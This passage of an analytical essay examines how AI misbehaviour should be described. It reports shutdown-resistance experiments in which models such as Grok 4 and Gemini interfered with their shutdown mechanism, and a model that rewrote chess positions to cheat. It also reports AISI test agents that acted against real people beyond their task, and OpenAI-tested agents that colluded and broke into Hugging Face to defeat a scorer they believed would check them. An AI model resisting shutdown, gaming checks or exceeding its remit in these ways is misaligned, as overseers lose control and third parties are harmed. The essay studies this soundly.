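OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. In the version with the simple warning, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing the main task or at least saving its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the model could not tell which of two demands took priority. They see a risk of accidents in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, but no strong evidence that the model was pursuing its own agenda.

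The 7 percent figure is not comparable with Palisade's rates. Palisade counted successful sabotage, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda also marked a run as non-compliant if the model saved its results or looked at a file before obeying. Gemini's failure to comply at once in 93 percent of runs therefore does not mean that it resisted as often as Grok 4, which did so in 93 percent.

A neutral description would record that several models interfered with the mechanism for shutting them down when a shutdown would have stopped them from finishing a task, and that the rate of interference depended heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. It would not attribute the interference to a survival drive or to ambiguous instructions.

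The last row of the table is the most useful for such a description. In the original set-up, staying switched on and finishing the task go together, much as the coin and the end wall do in CoinRun. Moving the shutdown to the end separates them, and all three models then shut down. So their behaviour in this environment was directed at finishing the task, not at staying on. That conclusion does not rely on the models' stated reasons. The 1,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence, but only in that exact situation.

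"Ambiguity" is itself a diagnosis, and not obviously the correct one. In the simple warning, Gemini was told that it must comply, but in 16 percent of runs it did something else first. One reader of the follow-up argued that the interesting fact was the model's reasoning that being shut down would interfere with the task, so it should prevent the shutdown. Clear instructions can override this reasoning in one case, but nobody can write an instruction for every harmful step that would help with some task. A co-author of the follow-up replied that a model may block a shutdown because it threatens the model's assigned task, or because training has made the model protect itself in general. Only the first tendency is needed to explain the results. The reader answered that the first was the worry all along, since a more capable model would apply the same reasoning to more tasks.

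The two agreed on what had happened but disagreed about what models will do in situations nobody has tried. Neutral wording helped by separating the established facts from that disagreement, but it also hid the reader's point, which was a prediction. On the remedy, the record shows only that rewording has to be checked model by model. Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's environment, and Grok 4 showed slightly more sabotage under a stricter prompt.

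### The warning from ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) discuss the early shutdown reports as part of a broader criticism of research on "scheming", meaning that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not share. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

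They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this and similar anecdotes as evidence of grammar. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted many of the signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange. The earlier researchers had never checked how often impressive combinations would turn up by chance.

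Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in work on scheming. Writers often repeat that GPT-4 tried to hire and deceive a worker on an odd-jobs website, but they leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. Many studies also have no control condition. In one, language models played chess against a strong program, and o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as "hacks", because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, and they point out that it might just have played a bad move.

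An agent's odd move can come from an unwanted aim or from a lack of skill, as in the CoinRun dispute. A neutral record would list rewritten boards separately from strange moves, and the rewritten boards would be alarming even if the agent's motive were unknown.

They recommend caution with words that attribute mental states. To call a false statement deception, for example, an experimenter has to show that the system accurately represented the truth when it made the statement. They think such words are sometimes reasonable, and they do not claim that scheming is impossible.

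On shutdown, they argue that a model told both to solve problems and to switch itself off has conflicting instructions, and that its wavering sounds sinister only because of the story. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better would waver in the same way, and nobody would worry. This is a good argument against inferring a survival drive, but a weaker one against worrying. The mechanism may be the same in both cases, but a diner can send back the wrong dessert, while a system that disables its own shutdown has removed a means of correcting it.

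Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that the stakes are high enough to justify acting on weak evidence. They answer that researchers should judge the evidence without regard to how frightening the conclusion is, because motivated judgement damages the field's credibility. Both positions can be right if people separate what they believe from the precautions they take. A laboratory can restrict a model after one well-documented case of sabotage without attributing a goal to it.

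They also consider the objection that a system able to scheme is dangerous whether or not it tends to. They grant that the ability creates some risk, but consider that risk smaller because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. In the shutdown experiments, Gemini always complied under the clearest instructions, which supports their answer. But Grok 4 resisted shutdown 97 percent of the time, which counts against assuming that models are fully compliant.

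Neutral wording meets only one of their demands. An isolated anecdote is weak evidence even when described without mental terms. Washoe's two signs would have proved just as little if the researchers had recorded them without interpreting them.

### Emergent misalignment and the coherence filter

Betley and colleagues further trained a language model on a narrow task, writing code with security holes, and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They named this emergent misalignment, and Summerfield and colleagues praise the study for its careful tests of generalisation. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists later versions of the experiment that used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, with similar results in three families of models.

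In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Two methods of adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty lowered the rate to 24.2 and 20.8 percent.

Such a rate depends on which answers researchers count. Betley and colleagues used another language model to score each answer twice, for how well it accorded with human values and for how coherent it was. They discarded the answers with low coherence scores and reported the share of misaligned answers among the rest. ("Coherent" here means only that a single answer makes sense, which is different from consistency between runs or persistence in new situations.)

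The filter is useful because narrow training can damage a model, and an alarming phrase amid nonsense is poor evidence of bad values. It works roughly like the first clause of the four-clause formulation, which excludes systems that have lost their skill. But it also classifies every answer as either a failure of ability or a possible sign of bad values before any are counted.

| Answers | Model A | Model B |
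|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | 10 | 60 |
| Coherent and harmful | 18 | 8 |
| Coherent and harmless | 72 | 32 |
| Misaligned share after the filter | 20% | 20% |
| Coherent and harmful, as a share of all answers | 18% | 8% |

The published rate would be the same for both, although A mostly works and B is mostly broken. The filter can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. If a remedy turned 9 of A's 18 harmful answers into gibberish and changed nothing else, A's rate would fall from 20 percent to 11 percent (9 of 81), and a reader might conclude that the model's values had improved.

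Sorting answers by coherence can also misclassify individual ones. A rambling answer that still recommends a lethal dose of a drug may be excluded as incoherent, though a patient could act on it. A fluent answer with the wrong dose is kept and counted as misaligned, though the model may have no better information about the drug. Training on bad medical advice could produce either a model that gives bad advice despite having better information or one that has lost that information, and the fluency of the answer does not show which.

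Neutral wording would be more informative here than the usual wording. Researchers could keep the filter, call the answers that pass it "coherent and harmful", and report the number of discarded answers beside the rate. "Misaligned" would then be a hypothesis about some of these answers, and they could test it by asking the model for the correct dose in another way.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

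A year after Summerfield and colleagues' warning, their own institute, AISI, published an *Incident Report* (2026) on a test of hacking ability in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In late July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

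The published count is 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. An action is unsanctioned if the testers had not permitted it, so the label can be applied without deciding what the agent wanted. The label still requires some judgement, because AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave the internet or other people alone. But AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, and that purpose is enough to make an action against a stranger unintended.

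Unlike a narrative account, a tally like this lets readers compare the seven models tested. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs. About 21 percent of the Mythos 5 runs contained an unsanctioned action, compared with about 3 percent of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs with the other models. The samples are small and come from one test, and AISI cautions that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

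The number 19 can also mislead readers into picturing separate incidents, when most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. Counting every action equally misses this persistence, which matters more for the danger than the total does. In terms of the four clauses, the important observation is that one agent kept working toward the same result by changing its approach when people got in its way.

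AISI's explanation is less neutral than its count. AISI says the agent acted as it did to complete its task, and that deception emerged as a by-product. It also points to misconfigured instructions, which in some runs gave the agent the false impression that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but says the behaviour also appeared in some runs with correct instructions. It leaves open whether, and when, the agent understood that it was affecting the real world.

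Other writers used stronger labels. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, classes the incident as "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher would hate. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* mentions deception in its headline. The count remains usable whichever description a reader prefers, and AISI could publish it while still analysing the agents' reasoning.

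### A motive for the attack on Hugging Face

A report from the same month did infer a motive. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research wrote METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Hjalmar Wijk, had proposed in 2019 to define malign failure without mentioning goals.

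About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. These counts don't explain why agents with a hacking exercise to complete would attack a company that had nothing to do with it.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many agents had received exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for another way to pass. They had already worked out the answers they were supposed to obtain by hacking, but they assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

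To check, the investigators had AI systems label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the exercise, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
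| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the exercise | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In the same analysis, the single main reason assigned to each agent was understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR thinks these two reasons often overlapped, and it found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

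The inferred motive for the attack was to defeat a transcript check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI did not run. An agent could therefore have passed by submitting the answer it had worked out. A count could not have revealed that the agents were wrong about the scorer. The attack required both this false belief and a readiness to cheat, so neither "wrong goal" nor "missing ability" describes it alone. Correcting the belief might well have prevented this break-in, but the agents would then have quietly handed in answers they had not earned.

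The simplest explanation, that each agent wanted to pass its own exercise, does not fit all the evidence either. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing because others would learn from the result. Their reasoning often mentioned helping their "peers". One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate, which might explain this. The agents may also have taken messages from other agents as instructions, which would make the explanation more like the one for the shutdown experiments.

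Summerfield and colleagues' objections apply fairly strongly here. They warn that written reasoning may only partly reflect what determines a model's actions, and METR had no comparison group of agents with the same access but solvable exercises. METR acknowledges other weaknesses. Its investigators spent six days on site and had no time to inspect the labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did most of the reading and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

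Identifying a motive also does not explain how the agents came to have it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and to judge whether a developer's countermeasures address the cause. Both questions were outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. METR's conclusion is therefore best used as a leading hypothesis, and the counts underlying it are the firmer record.

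### Whether the system knew

Developers still have to choose safeguards, and Google DeepMind has proposed choosing them by what the system knew. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. It classifies harm as misalignment when a system "knowingly" causes it against the developer's intent, and as a mistake when the system did not know that its outputs would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and overloads it.

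The distinction between mistakes and misalignment is meant to separate their remedies. For mistakes, the recommendations are to improve the system's capabilities, check its actions before they take effect, keep it away from situations with extreme stakes and release it in stages. For misalignment, the recommendations are better oversight in training, along with monitoring and restricted access that treat the system as an untrusted insider. Separating the remedies addresses the concern that making a system more capable in general can make it more dangerous if it has the wrong aim.

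However, in a footnote, Shah, Irpan and colleagues extend "knowingly" to cover a model with an "instinctive" bias and one that training has led to honestly believe a harmful action is good. By this definition, the CoinRun agent might count as knowingly running right, even though its internal state may not represent the coin at all. A wrong dose stated fluently could count too, depending on whether training had given the model a bias or merely removed a fact. Because the criterion no longer requires a plot or a concealed aim, it is more neutral than it sounds but also harder to apply.

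How the behaviour in the shutdown experiments is classified depends heavily on the definition. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who also contributed to the DeepMind plan, call it a risk of accidents because the model was not pursuing an agenda of its own. But a model that has read that it must allow a shutdown, and interferes anyway, appears to act knowingly against an instruction, though this depends partly on how it understood the situation. If it mistook the notice for a puzzle, its interference was closer to a mistake. In 33 percent of the non-compliant runs without the warning, and 89 percent of those with it, Gemini considered in its reasoning whether the notice was part of the real challenge.

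There is stronger evidence that agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were going beyond their assignment. METR's samples contained many passages in which agents recognised this, and none in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the assignment. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent declined to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the others did. By DeepMind's criterion this is misalignment, combined with a mistake about the scorer. Shah, Irpan and colleagues recognise that misalignment and mistakes can occur together, and advise using the remedies for both.

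That advice is harder to follow for AISI's agents, because improving an agent's judgement about what is real could help or hurt. If an agent took the people it targeted for characters in a simulation, better judgement might have stopped it. If it knew they were real, better judgement would not have stopped it, and could make later tests less reliable by helping the agent distinguish them from ordinary use. AISI chose measures that do not depend on what the agent believed: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and tests designed on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit.
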